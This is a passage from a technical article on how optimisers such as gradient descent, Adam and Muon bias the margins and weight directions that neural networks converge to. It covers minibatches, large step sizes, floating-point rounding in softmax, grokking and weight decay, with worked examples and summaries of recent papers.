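*Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) weakens the requirement further by comparing whole subspaces. It compares the space spanned by one layer's output directions with the space spanned by the next layer's input directions. One space may contain the other, the two may coincide, or the individual directions may match as well.

They argue that the dimension of the overlap is the only measure of alignment that does not depend on the choice of coordinates between the layers. This is true if a change of coordinates transforms both spaces in the same way. But in a linear network, a change that preserves the function replaces $W_1$ by $MW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2M^{-1}$, which generally transforms the two spaces differently. For example, take

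$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two spaces coincide at first. The change turns $W_1$ into $(1,1)^\top$ and leaves $W_2$ the same, so the spaces then overlap only at zero, although the product is still 1. The overlap therefore depends on more than the function. Rotations preserve both the overlap and the norm of the weights.

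Xiao and colleagues also study how the last layer aligns with its features. For squared loss, fixed features and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, they prove that the part of $W$ perpendicular to all the features shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. They have not yet tested whether $\lambda$ affects the speed of alignment as predicted. The proof also works for cross-entropy, because the gradient of either loss lies in the span of the features. Without weight decay, the perpendicular part stays constant, but on separable data its share of $W$ still tends to zero as the rest of $W$ grows.

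This result shows that the weights lie in the subspace spanned by the features, but not which directions within it become strong. In the example with inputs $(\pm10,\pm1)$, the features span the whole plane, so every classifier lies in that subspace.

Individual weight and feature directions are harder to match in a nonlinear network. Xiao and colleagues show that an activation function generally obstructs the match if its average response over the data is stronger in some directions than in others. They also use a commutator to measure this obstruction, which disappears in linear networks and in ReLU networks whose average response is the same in every direction.

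## What changes with the optimiser, the step size and the length of training?

The optimiser determines which margin training maximises. Gradient descent favours weights with a small Frobenius norm, idealised versions of Muon favour a small spectral norm, and full-batch Adam favours weights whose largest absolute value is small. In practice, rounding errors, weight decay or a limited number of steps often halt progress well before any of these biases takes full effect. This theory mostly does not apply to language models trained for about one pass over unpredictable text, because their training task is not separable.

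### Steepest descent in a norm

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of the same Frobenius norm. Measuring steps with another norm changes which direction is fastest. Steepest descent in a norm $\|\cdot\|$ adds $\eta\Delta$ to the weights, where

$$\Delta=\arg\max_{\|D\|\le1}\ \langle-\nabla\mathcal L,\,D\rangle .$$

For the Frobenius norm, $\Delta$ is the negative gradient rescaled to norm 1. The max-norm, which is the largest absolute entry of a matrix, gives sign descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount against the sign of its gradient. For the spectral norm, if $-\nabla\mathcal L=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$, then $\Delta=\sum_iu_iv_i^\top$, which keeps the singular directions but sets every non-zero singular value to 1.

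Muon applies the spectral step to a running average of past gradients, called momentum. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient changes slowly, the ratio is close to 1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent.

Suppose the gradient has singular values 4 and 1. Gradient descent adds $4\eta$ along the strong direction and $\eta$ along the weak one, while idealised Muon adds $\eta$ along both. The stable rank of the update is 1.06 for gradient descent and 2 for Muon. Muon therefore removes the early advantage of strong directions, but it also amplifies weak directions that contain only noise.

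The difference can persist to the end of training. In the earlier example with three classes and features of length 1, 1 and 1/2, the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm has singular values 1.73 and 1, while the one with the smallest spectral norm has two singular values of 1.65. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so raising the smaller one to that level doesn't increase the norm. Muon makes less difference in a deep linear network with one output, where each layer's gradient already has rank one.

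### Why the norm determines the margin

Consider the linear classifiers whose norm is 1, in the norm the optimiser uses. Let $\gamma$ be the largest value that the smallest lead can take among them. Moving the weights along the classifier that attains $\gamma$ raises every lead at a rate of at least $\gamma$. With the exponential loss, this lowers $\log\mathcal L$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and the steepest direction lowers it at least as fast.

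Small steps of total length $T$ therefore raise $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ by at least about $\gamma T$ and raise the norm of the weights by at most $T$. The smallest lead is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, so as $T$ grows, the ratio of this lead to the norm tends to its maximum, $\gamma$.

Fan and colleagues prove this for cross-entropy with any number of classes, using the average error probability in place of the loss. With steps that shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, the margin gap closes at a rate of about $\log t/\sqrt t$ for sign descent and spectral descent. For Adam, the best rate they prove is about $\log t/t^{1/3}$. These rates do not depend on the number of classes.

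More than one direction can have the maximal margin. In the earlier two-point example, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac12)$, gradient descent converges in direction to $(1,2)$, whereas sign descent from zero keeps the two weights equal and moves along $(1,1)$. Both directions have the largest possible max-norm margin, $1/2$, so the margin theorem does not determine which one an optimiser follows.

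### Nonlinear networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends these results beyond linear classifiers. It proves that Muon reaches a KKT point of a margin problem whose norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer, and that Adam reaches a KKT point of the corresponding problem for the max-norm of all the weights.

Their theorems apply to two-class problems in continuous time. The network must be homogeneous and have a continuous gradient, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks. They also assume that the direction of the weights converges to a direction with a positive margin. For a network of order $L$, the learning rate must fall faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, but its integral over time must be infinite. A rate of $1/t$ meets both conditions whenever $L > 1$.

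Decaying the learning rate makes the momentum average approach the current gradient in direction. Gradients shrink during training, so the average could otherwise overweight older, larger ones. A smaller learning rate slows the weights, and if they move slowly enough, the gradient hardly changes over the averaging period.

People often use Muon for weight matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. Gronich and Vardi show that this combination maximises a margin in a mixed norm that depends on the ratio of the two learning rates. Changing this ratio can therefore change the limiting classifier.

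The theory was tested on two-layer networks trained to tell odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent achieved the largest Frobenius margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest max-norm margins. The same ranking appeared with ordinary ReLU, although the extra condition that would extend the proof to ReLU seemed to fail. These experiments measured margins, so they do not show how Muon changes the singular values of large networks.

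### Stability constants and approximate Muon

In practice, adaptive optimisers such as Adam add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator of the update to avoid dividing by zero. This constant is negligible at first, but gradients on separable data tend to zero and eventually fall below $\varepsilon$. Adam then divides every gradient by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent.

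Fan and colleagues observed this change in a linear classifier with five classes. Adam first approached the max-norm margin, then began to approach the Frobenius margin after about 10,000 steps. The change came earlier when $\varepsilon$ was larger. The researchers argue that training usually ends before the change matters, because $\varepsilon$ is typically $10^{-8}$.

Muon has the same problem. Computing exact singular vectors is expensive, so the usual implementation divides the momentum by its Frobenius norm plus $\varepsilon$ and then applies the polynomial

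$$p(s)=3.4445s-4.7750s^3+2.0315s^5$$

five times to the singular values. Starting from singular values in the ratio 4 to 1, this gives 0.737 and 0.743, very close to the ideal equal step. A direction 4,000 times weaker than the strongest still gets only 0.12, compared with 0.70 for the strongest.

Near zero, the five polynomials together multiply every singular value by about 485, so once the gradient is far smaller than $\varepsilon$, the update is about $485/\varepsilon$ times the gradient. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that this version of Muon eventually maximises the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. The total difference between its updates and those of gradient descent is finite, while the weights grow without limit, so the difference does not change their limiting direction.

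The proof covers linear classifiers with two classes and constant step sizes. With the default $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$ and inputs of norm 1, the logistic version holds only for step sizes below about $8\times10^{-10}$, which is far too small for practical training. The transition also requires gradients well below $2\times10^{-10}$. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how Muon behaves in a typical run.

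Removing $\varepsilon$ does not necessarily restore the spectral margin. For a single example $A=\operatorname{diag}(2,1)$, the first diagonal entry of the Frobenius solution is twice the second, while the spectral solution has equal entries. Wu and colleagues show that with $\varepsilon=0$ and five polynomial steps, the ratio of the first entry to the second lies between 5/9 and 3/4, so the weaker direction gets more weight. They recover the spectral margin by switching to a cubic polynomial and applying it more times as training continues, though the required number of applications grows only logarithmically.

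### Minibatches

Most training computes each gradient from a small batch of examples. Stochastic gradient descent still reaches the Frobenius margin at any batch size if its steps are small enough, but optimisers that normalise their steps can behave differently.

The direction $(1,1)$ correctly classifies two examples whose label-multiplied inputs are $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$. Full-batch sign descent from zero finds this direction in its first step. With one example per step, sign descent from zero adds multiples of $(1,-1)$ for the first example and $(-1,1)$ for the second, so the weights stay on the line through zero and $(1,-1)$. On that line the two examples' margins are always negatives of each other, so the classifier never gets both right.

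Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, show that such failures are possible whenever normalised steepest descent without momentum uses more than one batch per pass. For cross-entropy with any number of classes, they prove that momentum brings the margin close to its maximum, with a gap that shrinks as the batches get larger or the momentum averages over more steps. Correcting each batch gradient with a full gradient from the start of the pass removes the gap, but the proven convergence rate is slower.

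Adam can reach a different margin with one example per step than with full batches, because its denominator changes. With full batches, the denominator depends on the square of the summed gradient. With one example per step, it depends on the sum of the squared gradients, which can be large even where the examples' gradients cancel.

Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, study data in which all the entries of each example have the same absolute value, such as $(2,2,2,-2)$. Adam's denominator is then nearly equal in every coordinate, so its steps over a pass through the data behave like weighted gradient descent. They prove that Adam with one example per step reaches the maximum Frobenius margin on such data if the loss tends to zero and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. On random Gaussian data, the same method tended to a direction that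 matched neither the Frobenius nor the max-norm solution.

Batch size seems to matter more than the order of the examples. In these experiments, keeping the order fixed, reshuffling before each pass and drawing examples at random gave nearly the same limit.

Sign descent with momentum keeps its max-norm preference at every batch size if the momentum parameter is close enough to 1. Baek and colleagues found that 0.99 was enough for ten examples, but their guarantee can require a value much closer to 1. For 1,000 examples of unit size in batches of 10, with a maximum margin of 0.1 and a permitted gap of 0.05, the guarantee requires a parameter above 0.999997.

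### Large steps

The linear theorem of Soudry and colleagues limits the step size so that the loss falls steadily. With the logistic loss, larger steps can make the loss rise and fall before it converges. Take label-multiplied inputs $(1,4)$ and $(1,-2)$, whose maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$. The theorem allows steps up to about 0.40. With a step size of 4, gradient descent from zero gives:

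| Step | Weights | Lead on $(1,4)$ | Lead on $(1,-2)$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 1 | (4, 4) | 20 | −4 | 4.02 |
| 2 | (7.9, −3.9) | −7.5 | 15.6 | 7.50 |
| 3 | (11.9, 12.1) | 60.5 | −12.3 | 12.3 |
| 4 | (15.9, 4.1) | 32.5 | 7.7 | 0.0005 |

The examples push the second weight in opposite directions, so each correction overshoots. Both examples push the first weight up, and it rises at every step until it is large enough to keep both leads positive. The gradient and the curvature of the loss are then tiny, so a step size of 4 no longer overshoots.

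The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, which limits the size of each overshoot. The slope of the exponential loss is unbounded, and the same step size makes training diverge.

Training with a step size of 0.39 takes about 5,400 steps to reach a loss of 0.0005, compared with four large steps. But it ends within 1° of the maximum-margin direction, whereas the four large steps end 14.5° away. Halving that 14.5° angle takes roughly another 14,000 steps at a step size of 4.

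Bao describes research in which training with large steps first oscillates towards an approximate maximum-margin direction and then settles. The steady growth of the first weight in the example fits this description, but the overshoot also leaves a sideways error. Large fixed steps can lower the loss much sooner without bringing the weights closer to the maximum-margin direction. Fan and colleagues report that the margin still converges only at the rate $1/\log t$ with such steps. Normalised gradient descent avoids this slowdown.

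### When the arithmetic runs out

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, where the loss can approach zero forever, but on a computer it eventually rounds to zero. Suppose both layers of a two-layer linear network have norm 10, are aligned and have rank one, and that their product points in a direction with margin 1. The example with the smallest lead then has a lead of $10\times10\times1=100$, so its loss is about $e^{-100}\approx4\times10^{-44}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so this loss rounds to zero if both layers grow to norm 10.2.

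Gradients usually become inaccurate much earlier. The standard softmax computation adds $e^{-m}$ to 1, where $m$ is the correct class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. With two classes, $m$ is the correct class's logit minus the other logit. When $m$ is large enough, the sum rounds to exactly 1, so the computed probability of the correct class is 1 and the gradient for its logit is zero.

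*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the thresholds. This table also shows the norm at which each layer of the example network would reach them.

| Number format | Largest usable $m$ | Norm of each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 4.1 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 6.1 |

The gradients for the wrong classes stay nonzero because computing them doesn't require adding a tiny number to 1. The gradients therefore no longer sum to zero across classes, and the sum of the rows of the last weight matrix, which would stay constant in exact arithmetic, starts to drift.

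With Adam, the loss can spike after the correct-class gradients have been zero, because Adam's average of squared gradients decays during that time. When an example drops back below the threshold, its gradient returns and Adam divides it by a very small number, which produces a huge step.

Barron and colleagues avoid the rounding error by calculating $e^{-m}$ separately, without changing the loss. They trained a small network to compute $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, without weight decay. With the standard calculation, test accuracy reached 61% and then fell to 23% after a spike. With the corrected calculation, it reached 85%.

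### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data perfectly. Researchers mostly study it on small arithmetic tasks, where a network can memorise the training examples before it learns the general rule.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) link growing logits to why a network generalises late and why it sometimes never does. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 113. After the networks reached perfect training accuracy, the gradient pointed largely in a direction that only scales up the logits, usually by scaling up the weights. Scaling up the logits lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

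The theory of homogeneous networks predicts this behaviour, since the weights and the negative gradient are parallel at a KKT point. Scaling up the weights also shrinks the gradient in every other direction, which slows useful changes to the features. If rounding sets the gradients to zero before the network has found the rule, learning stops.

The experiments support this explanation. When the network trained on 40% of all pairs without weight decay, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more training pairs, test accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when the rounding errors appeared, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic.

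Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits. The networks generalised without weight decay even as their weight norms increased, so grokking does not require the norm to fall. The change prevents rounding errors, but it also gives the loss a polynomial tail, and as we saw, gradient descent on such a loss need not maximise the margin. The corrected softmax of Barron and colleagues therefore isolates the effect of rounding better, and it also improves generalisation.

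Another intervention removes the part of the gradient that only scales the logits. With this change, test accuracy rose without the usual delay. For a homogeneous network, that part points along the weight vector, so removing it keeps the norm constant when steps are very small. Training then minimises the loss at a fixed norm instead of letting the norm grow without bound.

An older explanation is that grokking is a late change in implicit bias. According to Prieto and colleagues, several papers link grokking to a transition from lazy training, where the features barely change, to feature learning. These papers include examples of grokking in shallow networks trained with squared loss and no weight decay.

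There is reason to expect a similar change with cross-entropy. While the weights stay close to their initial values, the network behaves like a linear classifier on its initial features, and training can fit the data by increasing the margin on those features. Once the weights move far enough, the KKT conditions apply to features that training has changed. If the initial features are enough to memorise the training data and the later ones represent the rule, test accuracy rises late in training.

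The two explanations are compatible, because logit growth can delay the change in features and rounding can prevent it. The delay also depends on how easily the network can memorise the data. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by a random 14-digit binary code instead of a one-hot vector, training and test accuracy rose together.

### Weight decay as a stopping point

With the weight decay penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$, weights can no longer lower the total loss by growing forever. For one linear weight $w$, an input of 1 and the exponential loss, the minimum satisfies

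$$e^{-w}=\lambda w .$$

The solution is $w=7.2$ for $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and $w=15.7$ for $\lambda=10^{-8}$. Making weight decay 10,000 times weaker only about doubles the weight.

Weight decay also stops the weights short of the maximum-margin direction. In the earlier two-point example, $w_2/w_1$ should tend to 2 without weight decay. With $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the ratio at the minimum is 1.67, which gradient flow without weight decay reaches at about $t=4{,}100$. With $\lambda=10^{-8}$, it is 1.83. The weights therefore converge to a finite point instead of growing indefinitely, and the direction of that point approaches the maximum-margin direction as $\lambda$ tends to zero.

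AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, shrinks the weights separately from the normalised gradient step. If training settles at a point where the gradient of a weight $\theta_i$ is $g_i$, then

$$\frac{g_i}{|g_i|+\varepsilon}+\lambda\theta_i=0 .$$

The fraction is always between −1 and 1, so no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. This limits the max-norm, which is consistent with Adam's implicit bias on separable data. If the gradient is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the equation becomes $g_i\approx-\varepsilon\lambda\theta_i$, which is the condition for ordinary weight decay of strength $\varepsilon\lambda$.

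Gradients fall exponentially as the leads grow, so Barron and colleagues predict that $m$ stops at about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or 18.4 for the default $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$. In small networks trained on modular addition with strong weight decay, $m$ levelled off near the predicted values across many settings of $\varepsilon$, but it kept rising without weight decay. The predicted limit of 18.4 is just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, so a standard softmax runs into rounding errors before weight decay can stop the growth.

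### One pass over unpredictable text

Language models train on text in which the same context can have several continuations. Suppose one word follows a context three quarters of the time and another follows it the rest of the time. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the first word's logit exceeds the second's by $\ln3\approx1.1$. Doubling both logits raises the loss to 0.65. As with contradictory examples in the linear case, the optimal gap between the logits is finite.

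Long contexts rarely repeat exactly, so almost every long context in a fixed corpus has just one observed continuation. A sufficiently large model trained for enough passes could memorise all of these continuations. The training set would then be separable, and the weights could grow without limit.

In a single pass over the data, the model sees each example before it could have memorised it. If the examples arrive in random order, the gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on new text. That loss includes the uncertainty about the next word, so overconfidence raises it. The model has no fixed set of perfectly classified examples on which training keeps increasing the smallest margin.

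The weights can still grow for a long time in some directions. If a word never follows a certain context in the training data, every example of that context pushes the word's logit down, and it can keep falling relative to the others. This resembles the linear result for partly separable data, in which some weights converge while others grow. Fine-tuning a language model for many passes over a small dataset with predictable answers is closer to the separable case, so the margin results are more relevant there.
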